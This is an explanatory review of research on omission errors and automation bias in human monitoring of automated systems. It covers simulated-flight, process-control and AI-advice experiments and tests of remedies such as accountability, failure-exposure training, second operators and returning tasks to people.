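# Reducing omission errors in automated monitoring: accountability, training with failures, and returning tasks to people

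## What is an omission error, and why do people miss what automation does not flag?

Automated monitoring systems watch instruments, records or images for signs of trouble and alert a person when they find some. Their users include pilots, nuclear power plant operators, and doctors who prescribe drugs or read scans. The systems catch most problems, but the people who use them tend to miss the ones the systems don't flag, including many they would have caught without automation. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call such a lapse an omission error. They began to measure it in simulated flight in the early 1990s and have since tested ways to reduce it, including holding operators accountable for their work, exposing them to automation failures during training, and returning the monitoring task to them from time to time.

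In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, the psychologist Linda Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an aircraft on autopilot that drifts from its planned altitude without triggering an alert. The pilot could see the drift by comparing the altimeter with the flight plan. If the pilot leaves it uncorrected because there was no alert, that is an omission error. The drift is an automation miss, an event that the automation should have flagged but did not. Operators' detection rate is the share of these misses that they notice. A pilot would make a commission error by climbing because the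 system wrongly announced that the aircraft was too low, even though the altimeter showed the correct height.

Automation bias is the habit behind both errors. The pilot relies on the alert, or the lack of one, instead of looking at the altimeter. Complacency means checking an automated function less than its reliability warrants. Whether a pilot who looks less often is making a mistake depends on what the pilot would have to neglect in order to look, even though "complacency" sounds like a reproach. Researchers long treated bias and complacency as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

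All these terms apply only when the evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues include this condition in their concept of automation bias, so a pilot who misses the drift because he has no altimeter, or no time to read it, has not shown automation bias.

### Relying on silence and complying with an alarm

A person who acts when an alarm sounds complies with it, while a person who takes no action when it is silent relies on it. Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in the early 2000s, and Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) based an experiment on it in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Omission errors come from too much reliance, and commission errors from too much compliance. Both terms describe only behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that neither implies a particular psychological cause. An operator may rely on silence out of confidence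 in the system or because they are busy with another task.

How much trust each signal deserves is a matter of conditional probability. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, set out the two quantities:

- Positive predictive value = P(problem | alarm), the chance that there is a problem when the alarm sounds. Compliance should depend on this.
- Negative predictive value = P(no problem | no alarm), the chance that all is well when the alarm is silent. Reliance should depend on this.

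How often an alarm's warnings and silences are correct depends on its hit rate, its false-alarm rate and, to a large degree, how common problems are. Suppose 100 of 2,000 checks involve a real problem, and the alarm catches 90 of them but also sounds on 95 of the 1,900 checks without one. Only 90 of its 185 warnings, or 49%, are correct. It stays silent on the other 1,815 checks, and only 10 of those involve a problem. Its silence is therefore correct 99.4% of the time, even though it misses one problem in ten. An operator who learns from experience will come to doubt this alarm's warnings and trust its silence.

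False alarms weaken reliance as well as compliance, although in principle they should weaken only compliance. Dixon and colleagues had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for readings outside a safe range. One group had an aid that never missed a failure but often gave false alarms. Silence from this aid always meant that the gauge was in the safe range, yet during silent periods this group followed the target less accurately than a group with a flawless aid, presumably because they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. Wiczorek and colleagues found the same effect with 60 students who searched blurred grids for the digit 3. A red cue meant that the digit was probably there and a green cue that it probably was not. In the two groups compared here, green cues were right 90% of the time. People relied on green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time,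 but did not rely on them at all when red cues were right only 75% of the time.

Driving research has found the same effect. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator study in which drivers whose warning system often gave false alarms had learned to ignore it, and so suffered less when it missed a hazard. People keep watching for hazards themselves when an aid often gives false alarms, but they have little reason to when it is quiet and nearly always right. Omission errors are therefore more of a problem with good automation than with bad.

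### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss events without automation, so a high miss rate alone is little evidence that automation causes misses. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed this by comparing how often people missed the same events with and without an aid.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events and give faulty instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of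 the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Any response to an event the aid missed, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing it.

Skitka reports that the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unflagged events on average. The unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six.

Yet the aided students did better overall. The breakdown shows where they gained and where they lost.

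| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked properly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid stayed silent (automation miss) | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The last two columns are averages per student. Students without the aid received no instructions, so their figure for wrong instructions comes from subtraction. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events than students without it, and about six fewer on the events where it failed. Removing the aid to eliminate omission errors would therefore have made total performance worse. If the aid had failed on 30 events instead of 12, removing it would probably have improved total performance.

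The NASA report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the six unflagged events as 65%, but it should be 59%. The group missed a mean of 2.44 of the six events, and the overall total of 88.67 is correct only with that mean. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which appeared after the November 1999 journal article on the experiment, reports that the aided group missed 41% of these events, which agrees with the mean, and the unaided group missed 3%. It also gives 65% as the rate of commission errors, which matches the average of 3.92 wrong instructions out of six that students followed. The 65% in the NASA report therefore looks like the commission error rate, given by mistake as the accuracy on unflagged events.

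The aided students missed two in five of the events the aid left out, even though they underrated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Knowing in general that a system is fallible does not seem to be enough to keep people looking.

### Two simulated workplaces

Much of the evidence on remedies comes from two computer simulations, and their differences affect what researchers can measure with each.

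The first is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of flight tasks that J. R. Comstock and R. J. Arnegard developed at NASA. Like the simulation that Skitka used, it puts several jobs on one screen. The operator holds a moving target in place with a joystick, switches pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks balanced, and watches engine gauges for malfunctions. Experimenters can automate any of these jobs, but in the monitoring studies they usually automate the gauges. The automation detects most malfunctions, and the operator has to catch the rest. The main result is the share of malfunctions that people caught, which is only an indirect sign of how often they looked.

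The second is AutoCAMS, which simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits. When a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, an automated aid identifies the fault and proposes a repair. The operator supervises the system while doing small side tasks, such as logging carbon dioxide readings at intervals. Tank levels and flow rates stay hidden until the operator opens them, so the computer records every check. Researchers can measure complacency directly by comparing the readings an operator opened with those needed to verify a diagnosis. AutoCAMS is less suited to studying omission errors because its aid mostly gives advice. Many of the failures that experimenters plant in it are wrong diagnoses, which test commission errors, and only some are failures to flag a fault.

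The two kinds of failure do not affect people equally. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people several trials with a perfect decision aid in a process-control simulation. The aid then failed for the first time, giving one group no advice and the other wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more, while missing advice mostly slowed people down. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite pattern in a task with alerting displays, where 96 participants failed to detect automation misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms. People in the first study could notice that the advice was missing, but an alarm that fails to sound looks the same as a moment when nothing is wrong. A remedy that works against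 wrong advice may therefore do nothing for omissions, so remedies need to be tested separately on each kind of failure.

### Twenty minutes under automation

The best-known monitoring experiments used the flight battery. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments in which 40 people worked through four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand while the automation monitored the gauges. The automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

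After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation detected far fewer of its failures than people with variable automation. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues reported detection rates in a paper for a navy collection edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. Participants caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges manually. With automation, they caught about 32% of the malfunctions it missed.

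These participants had no flight training. Eight experienced pilots in the same paper did better, but they also detected fewer malfunctions under automation (about 55%) than by hand (about 70%). Because the sample was small, the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect among pilots than of its size.

In a 1993 study, people missed automation failures only when they also had to track a target and manage fuel. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This suggests that the additional tasks caused the misses, since the gauges were evidently easy enough to read.

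Most real equipment does not fail repeatedly within half an hour, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session. People who had several tasks to run were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. One failure per person gives only a coarse measure, but this design is closer to the case that worries engineers, in which the automation fails once after working for a long time.

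### Why attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these results to attention. In their review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

In the flight battery, an operator who neglects the joystick sees the target slide away at once, but neglecting the gauges usually has no visible effect, because the automation deals with almost everything that goes wrong there. Checking the gauges slightly reduces tracking accuracy and almost always shows that all is well, so operators check less often. When the automation does miss something, no sound or light draws the operator's eye to the gauge, and an operator who does not see the miss learns nothing from it. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that a student had overlooked returned to its safe range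 by itself after ten seconds and the flight continued, so the student had no sign of the failure and no new reason to rely less on the aid.

The evidence for each step is uneven. The contrast between single and multiple tasks in 1993 makes it clear that competing tasks matter, and Foroughi and colleagues also found worse detection under high workload. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants overlooked some of the prescribing errors that clinical software failed to warn them about, and the results did not fit a workload explanation. The researchers had expected harder tasks and interruptions to raise the number of errors, but neither did. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks such as reading heart traces and looking for cancer on scans. If the aided students in Skitka's study had moved their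 attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly.

These findings don't refute the account, but they suggest that a second task is only one of the things that can make checking harder. Glancing at a gauge takes almost no effort, so in the flight battery people may stop doing it only when they have to look at something else. Checking a prescription takes knowledge and effort even when the prescriber has nothing else to do. Skitka calls avoiding that effort the road of least cognitive effort, and people can take it whether they have one task or three.

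There is strong evidence at the extremes that people miss more failures when the automation rarely misses them. Dixon and colleagues gave one group of students an aid that missed 32 of the 40 failures in the session, and told them beforehand what kind of error to expect. These students wrongly accepted the absence of an alert on only 5% of the failures the aid missed. The effect is harder to find between more ordinary levels of reliability. Foroughi and colleagues had people watch three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Detection hardly differed between the displays, and eye tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally among them. They seem to have judged the system as a whole. If so, operators will not automatically watch the least reliable part of an installation most closely, even after seeing it fail.

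The third step, the small reward for looking, also has a social side. Aviation Today reports several explanations from Skitka that go beyond saving effort. People work less hard in a group than alone (social loafing), and they may treat a computer as another member of the group and feel less responsible for a job they share with it. Her data fit this to a degree. Among 39 students who had the aid, those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility missed more of the unflagged events (a correlation of 0.44), as did those who believed it made them more accurate (also 0.44). Students who estimated that the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to miss fewer events (−0.35). Skitka's text interprets this last correlation in the opposite direction, but it is negative in her table. However, the students filled in the questionnaire after flying, so some of those who missed events may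 have decided only afterwards that the computer was responsible for them.

### Where the three remedies are meant to act

Accountability, the expectation of having to explain and justify one's work to someone else, is meant to motivate operators. It gives them a personal reason not to skip checks, while leaving the gauges and the failure rate unchanged. It also addresses their sense that the computer has taken over the responsibility. If operators missed events only because they cannot look everywhere at once, accountability should do little, so its effect helps show how much of the problem is unwillingness to look.

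Failure-exposure training makes the automation fail while operators are learning to use it, in order to change what they expect of it. Skitka's students had been told that their aid was fallible and even overestimated how often it failed, so the hope is that experiencing a failure changes behaviour in a way that being told about one does not. Dixon's students, who caught nearly everything, had both been warned about failures and experienced them, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

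Adaptive task allocation moves a task between the automation and a person during work, on a schedule or in response to performance, whereas static automation keeps the same task throughout. In these experiments it usually takes the form of a manual block, a limited period in which the operator takes over a task that is normally automated. The block is meant to increase the operator's involvement, because watching the gauges becomes one more job that goes wrong if neglected. Parasuraman and his colleagues found that detection stayed higher for a while after the automation took over again, but the reason is less settled. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers a computational explanation of both the decline in detection under automation and its recovery, because psychological theory had fallen well behind the experiments. An operator who watches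 the gauges by hand for ten minutes also sees malfunctions again, and may come to expect more of them.

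## Is it enough to warn operators, remind them to check or add a second person?

An employer can start simply, by explaining the problem to operators, putting a reminder on their screens, or relying on the second person already present in many cockpits and control rooms. Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment that tested all three, using the same simulated flight tasks as the comparison of students with and without an aid.

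Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, making 96 crews in all. Each student flew four flights. In a pair, the pilot did all the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, and also did 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

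As in the earlier experiment, every crew heard that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map could not. The experimenters told some crews that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also had to verify, but the experimenters first explained automation bias and its two kinds of error, and said that watching the instruments while the aid is silent prevents omissions. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction.

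Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The second person, the type of briefing and the prompt made no significant difference to that number. The explanation did reduce commission errors, but crews who had heard it still followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, or more than two in five. Crews told that they could verify followed 3.84, and crews told that they must followed 3.31. Neither the prompt nor the order to verify without the explanation had a measurable effect.

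The result on omissions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of omissions varied a lot between crews (a standard deviation of 1.81). With 48 crews in each group, the averages had to differ by about 0.7 omissions to reach significance, and by about 0.9 when comparing two of the three briefings. The study had a fair chance of detecting a remedy that halved omissions, but would probably have missed one that cut them by a fifth.

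### Why the explanation helped only with wrong instructions

The prompt could hardly have reduced omissions because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, and the order to verify also applied only to instructions. The explanation was a fairer test because crews who received it were also told to watch the instruments when the aid gave no instruction, but it had no measurable effect on omissions.

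A likely reason is that the two kinds of error call for very different amounts of checking. An instruction comes at a definite moment and points to a particular gauge or map position, so a student who remembers the warning has to look at one thing once. When the aid is silent, the student has no cue for when or where to look. In the earlier experiment with this simulation, the aid gave about 12 instructions per flight, and checking each of them is much easier to keep up than watching for unannounced gauge events. An overlooked gauge righted itself after ten seconds, so a student who wanted to be sure of catching every such event had to look at all four gauges every ten seconds, or 50 times per flight, while also tracking the target.

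Another study in the NASA report suggests that people who follow wrong instructions mostly haven't looked at the contrary evidence. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to a fault in the other. The experimenters stated how reliable each source was and asked which engine to shut down. The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator were failing to check the gauges, rather than checking them and still believing the aid. If so, a warning that gets operators to look at the gauges once, at the right moment, can prevent a commission error. But choosing between two stated probabilities on paper is easier than noticing a conflict during a flight.

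People may still miss an automated system's omissions when they look for them. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone on unmarked images. Others received images on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects in red, and were told to find any it had missed. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images and missed five in the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

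The images were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they had inspected. Both groups inspected almost the entire surface and rated their effort as high. The researchers suspect that students working after the robot paid less attention to what they uncovered. A reminder to look would not have helped these students much, because they were already looking.

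### Warnings about advice from AI systems

Two more recent studies are relevant to warnings and training, but both concern the use of advice. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two written notices for people who use AI systems that rank job applicants. The 93 participants, mostly students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that scored the applicants' suitability. The researchers planted three errors for each job: the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title.

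A control group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that errors might occur and that it was essential to check. Instead of this warning, a third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The error warning increased some kinds of checking but did not significantly improve people's choices. For the first job, people who had read the warning opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with about 8 in the control group. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for that job, compared with 4.10 in the control group, and 4.39 for the second job, compared with 4.46. The scores left little room for improvement, but the warned group also misdirected some of its extra effort.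 For the second job, it spent more time than the control group on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personality, which did not reveal the planted errors. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly than the control group did.

The responsibility notice made people feel more responsible, but it did not significantly change their checking or their choices. This result is discouraging for accountability, though a paragraph about the law is a weak form of it. Missing the underrated applicant is close to an omission error, since someone who looks only at the top of the ranking will never notice that applicant. But the score combines all correct selections, so we can't tell from it whether either notice helped people find the underrated applicant.

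In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the rounds used to measure automation bias, and the public in 9.0%, but those rounds include some in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

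West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this training made the difference. The study compares two existing populations, which differ in many other ways. The cadets were better at the task to begin with (77% correct in practice, against 52%), a larger share of them were men, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and background in AI. However, background in AI did not itself predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The study also could not measure omissions, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

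### Two people watching the same automation

A second person should help a great deal if the two work independently. If each finds 70% of the problems, the chance that both miss a given problem is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so together they find 91% (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*).

Skitka's crews caught about 69% of the unannounced events. If one student could catch about as many, two students checking independently should have missed fewer than 0.6 of the six events on average, instead of 1.85. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size but found none. This may be partly because the co-pilots also had multiplications to do. Social loafing may also have contributed, but the experiment did not record how much each person checked.

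For *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant and supervised an automated system that displayed a diagnosis for each of 144 reaction chambers. Fully checking a diagnosis took two clicks. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was supervising the same chambers and that only the team's result would count.

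| Who was supervising | Chambers fully checked, of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 |
| One member of a pair | 84.56 |
| Both members of a pair combined | 125.00 |

The combined figure counts every chamber that at least one partner checked, and it was not significantly higher than the figure for one person alone. Two people working independently, each checking as often as the solo participants, would have covered about 137 chambers. The pairs did better at first, but they had lost most of their lead after the first two of the twelve four-minute blocks, as people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less. The two groups did not differ significantly in their reported motivation, so a supervisor could not have detected the loafing by asking.

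The automation made no errors in this experiment, so the figures measure checking, not missed failures. The screen also showed a diagnosis for each chamber, so people knew when to check, which they would not if an alarm failed to sound.

Some ways of using two people do preserve the benefit of a second check. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, participants searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither showed any sign of loafing, and pairs found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. No automation had screened these images, so the experiments did not test whether double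 inspection makes up for a machine's misses.

Making each person's contribution visible also helps when two people monitor at the same time. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) assigned 46 people to work alone, with a partner, or with a partner knowing that each would get feedback on their own monitoring. People with a partner checked the automation less and were more likely to miss its unexpected failures. Expecting individual feedback reduced this effect.

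*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that also measured how well the pairs did together. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. Together, the two partners did no better than one person working alone.

A second person can still help even if each partner finds 25% fewer failures than they would alone. For example, if one person alone finds 70% of failures, two partners working independently with that loss still find 77% between them. The benefit disappears only if people alone already find about 89%, or if partners tend to overlook the same failures. Such overlap is plausible when both are watching the same automation and have the same reasons to trust it.

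When partners in the 2018 experiments expected feedback on their own performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did. Expecting feedback made up for the effort people lost by sharing the task. The experiments did not offer feedback to people working alone, so they do not show whether expecting it would also help a lone operator miss fewer failures.

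## Does making operators answerable for their work reduce omissions?

Even without a partner to rely on, an operator can leave the monitoring to the machine. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), the main experiment on the subject, tested whether accountability discourages this. Mosier and Skitka had addressed the idea earlier with Heers and Marchioro in a one-page conference report, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (1994).

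Students in the 2000 experiment did the same kind of simulated flight tasks as those in Skitka's NASA studies, with an aid that could miss events and give wrong instructions. The researchers led some students to expect that they would have to justify their work, and varied what they would have to justify. Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability didn't change the screen or the number of things to watch, so at least some of the omissions must have come from how students chose to divide their attention.

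An overlooked gauge counts against the student under either of these two goals, but it might not under a narrower one. A student held accountable only for keeping the marker on its target would do best by ignoring the gauges, so accountability for too narrow a goal could plausibly increase omissions. Many real jobs have narrow goals like this, such as the number of cases closed per hour.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omissions to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to neglecting contrary information and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement. The NASA questionnaire fits this explanation. Skitka found that students' belief that the aid let them off-load responsibility correlated more strongly with commission errors (0.66) than with omissions (0.44). Squaring these correlations shows that the belief can account for about 44% of the differences between students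 in commission errors and 19% in omissions. If accountability works by restoring people's sense that the job is theirs, it should therefore reduce commission errors more than omissions.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in the earlier experiments the researcher acted as an authority figure and was present throughout. People comply more readily with an authority who is nearby, so the researcher's presence may explain part of the effect of accountability. This matters in practice because the person a night-shift operator answers to is usually not on site.

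### Airline pilots

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the same remedy on professional pilots in *Automation Bias*, published two years before the student experiment. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computers manage much of the flight and present it on screens. In the study, they flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The researchers made only some of the pilots accountable, and this had no significant effect on performance.

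In a further analysis of the data, the researchers found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, described a similar pattern in two groups of participants, where people who saw themselves as accountable showed less automation bias. Their result does not separate omission errors from commission errors. It also may not be independent evidence, because the same four people wrote both papers and may have used some of the same flights.

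Pilots who felt accountable also checked more, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, because nobody assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots are likely to do both, whatever an experimenter tells them before the flight. The pilots' performance could also have influenced how accountable they said they felt. If they described their attitudes after flying, those who had caught the problems had more reason to say they felt accountable than those who had missed them.

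Experience alone could also explain the correlation. In the same study, more experienced pilots made more omission errors, and they may also have felt less answerable to a researcher in a simulator. The researchers ran this analysis only after the planned comparison had shown no effect, which raises the odds of a chance finding.

The legal notice that Kupfer and colleagues tested gives a more direct reason for doubt, because it made participants feel responsible but did not lead them to check more. However, they were choosing job applicants from a dashboard, which is very different from flying.

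Accountability may still help professionals, even though it had no significant effect among the pilots. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and to regulators, and most people would be especially careful when flying a simulator in front of researchers. An extra demand to justify themselves may therefore have added little to the accountability both groups of pilots already felt. For a student with nothing at stake, the same demand may be the main reason to care about the gauges. If so, accountability would help most in jobs where people currently answer to nobody for their monitoring, and least in jobs like flying.

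### What two later experiments measured

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) tested accountability in a simulated combat task. Fifty-two students identified targets with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

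Wilkins counts Shah and Bliss's study among those in which accountability reduced omission and commission errors, but their finding is about identification errors in general. In combat, these include attacking one's own side and failing to identify an enemy. Failing to identify an enemy can be an omission if the aid failed to flag it, but an overall error count can't show whether accountability affected those omissions. The aids were also much less reliable than most automation that people rely on at work, and an aid that is wrong 20% or 40% of the time gives people frequent reminders to check for themselves.

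Wilkins's own experiment shows how accountable people used their effort, though it did not measure omissions. Forty participants played a 16-minute game in which they ran one hospital and a computer agent ran another. Players assigned doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients and could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff back similarly. Half of the players read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half were told that a hard-drive fault had prevented the computer from collecting data. To make this believable, Wilkins left an unplugged drive in plain sight beside the computer.

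| Average per player | Expected an interview | Expected no record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated in the agent's hospital | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in the player's hospital | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in both | 137.55 | 135.8 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. Players who expected an interview lent more staff, so the agent treated more patients and the players themselves treated fewer. The combined total was 1.75 patients higher for these players, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 fewer to 5 more. They also did not report significantly more effort or mental demand. Accountability seems to have redirected their work without clearly increasing the number of patients the two hospitals treated. The same could happen in monitoring, where an accountable operator might watch the gauges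 more closely but track less accurately.

Wilkins's two groups differed both in whether they expected an interview and in whether they thought anyone was recording them, so the design can't separate the two effects. Perhaps expecting to be recorded was enough, in which case an employer could save the cost of the interviews. Players who expected an interview also did not report feeling more ready to justify their decisions. They rated their readiness at 5.55 out of 7, compared with 5.95 in the other group, a difference that was not significant.

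*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, describes the same design with the same number of participants. It appears to be a second report of this experiment, so it should not count as a replication.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Operators may have to justify how they worked (process accountability) or answer for the result (outcome accountability). For example, a control-room operator might have to explain how often she read the tank levels and why she chose that interval, or she might have to explain why a leak went unnoticed for an hour.

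Psychologists have studied accountability far more in ordinary judgement than in work with automation. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews that research to identify when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. According to Wilkins's summary, accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know their audience's views.

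Philip Tetlock's earlier essay *Accountability* (1985) suggests why both conditions matter. People prefer the easiest solution. If they know the views of the person they will answer to, the easiest solution is to adopt a position that person will like, which Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic. If they don't know those views and have yet to decide, they may have to think the matter through. In one of his studies, which used a murder trial, accountability made people's reading of the evidence depend less on their preconceptions, but only if they learned they would be held accountable before they saw the evidence.

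The timing condition is essential in monitoring because an operator who learns at the end of a shift that she must account for it cannot go back and look at a gauge. The condition is also easy to meet. Keeping the audience's views unknown is harder because, as Wilkins notes, people in most real settings know their audience, such as a manager. The manager probably has no opinion about a particular gauge reading, but everyone in the control room is likely to know whether the manager cares more about thoroughness or speed.

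Accountability can also push different people in opposite directions. *Do the Right Thing* compared staff from account-services and creative departments who used research findings to make predictions. Accountability led the account-services staff to give the research more weight and the creative staff to give it less. It also made people more confident in their predictions, regardless of their accuracy. If the same happens in monitoring, an accountable operator may become more certain that all is well without being right more often.

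Many researchers on judgement prefer process accountability, in which people answer for their procedure rather than the outcome. Experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in which people judged the attitudes of others, favoured this approach. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but doesn't tell the batter how to do it. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experimental case for process accountability and discusses its limitations.

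The results of a much larger and longer experiment favoured holding people accountable for outcomes. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015, during the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Its 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers gave everyone the same 90 minutes of training, then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. The outcome group was accountable only for the accuracy of its forecasts. The process group was accountable for how its members made their forecasts. Half of each member's process score came from counts of activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts, and half from other forecasters' ratings of the member's written reasoning. A hybrid group was accountable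 equally for accuracy and process.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what actually happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Someone who puts 75% on the answer that turns out to be right, and 25% on the other, scores

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

When the researchers scored each group's averaged forecasts, the outcome group did best with 0.28, followed by the hybrid group with 0.30 and the process group with 0.33. The outcome group's advantage grew over the ten months. A separate group of forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.41, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers had recruited them differently and had not trained them. One clear benefit of process accountability was that the group's written explanations did more to help other people improve their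 forecasts.

The researchers had predicted that process accountability would hold people back in the long run, because people who answer for their method tend to stay with standard practice even when trial and error would teach them something better. That is a serious drawback in forecasting, where nobody knows the best method. It matters less in the simulated flights that Skitka used, where the gauges were always right and the best way to catch an unannounced event was to look at them. Operators of real plants are in between, because they have established procedures for reading instruments but also meet faults that the writers of those procedures did not foresee.

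### Omissions that nobody discovers

Forecasting also differs from monitoring in how people find out that they were wrong. Every question in the tournament had an end date, and forecasters in the outcome group received an accuracy score each time a question closed, about three times a month. In monitoring, an overlooked problem may never come to light. Only the experimenters' records showed that a student in Skitka's simulation had missed a gauge, and a workplace has no such record of problems that nobody there knows about.

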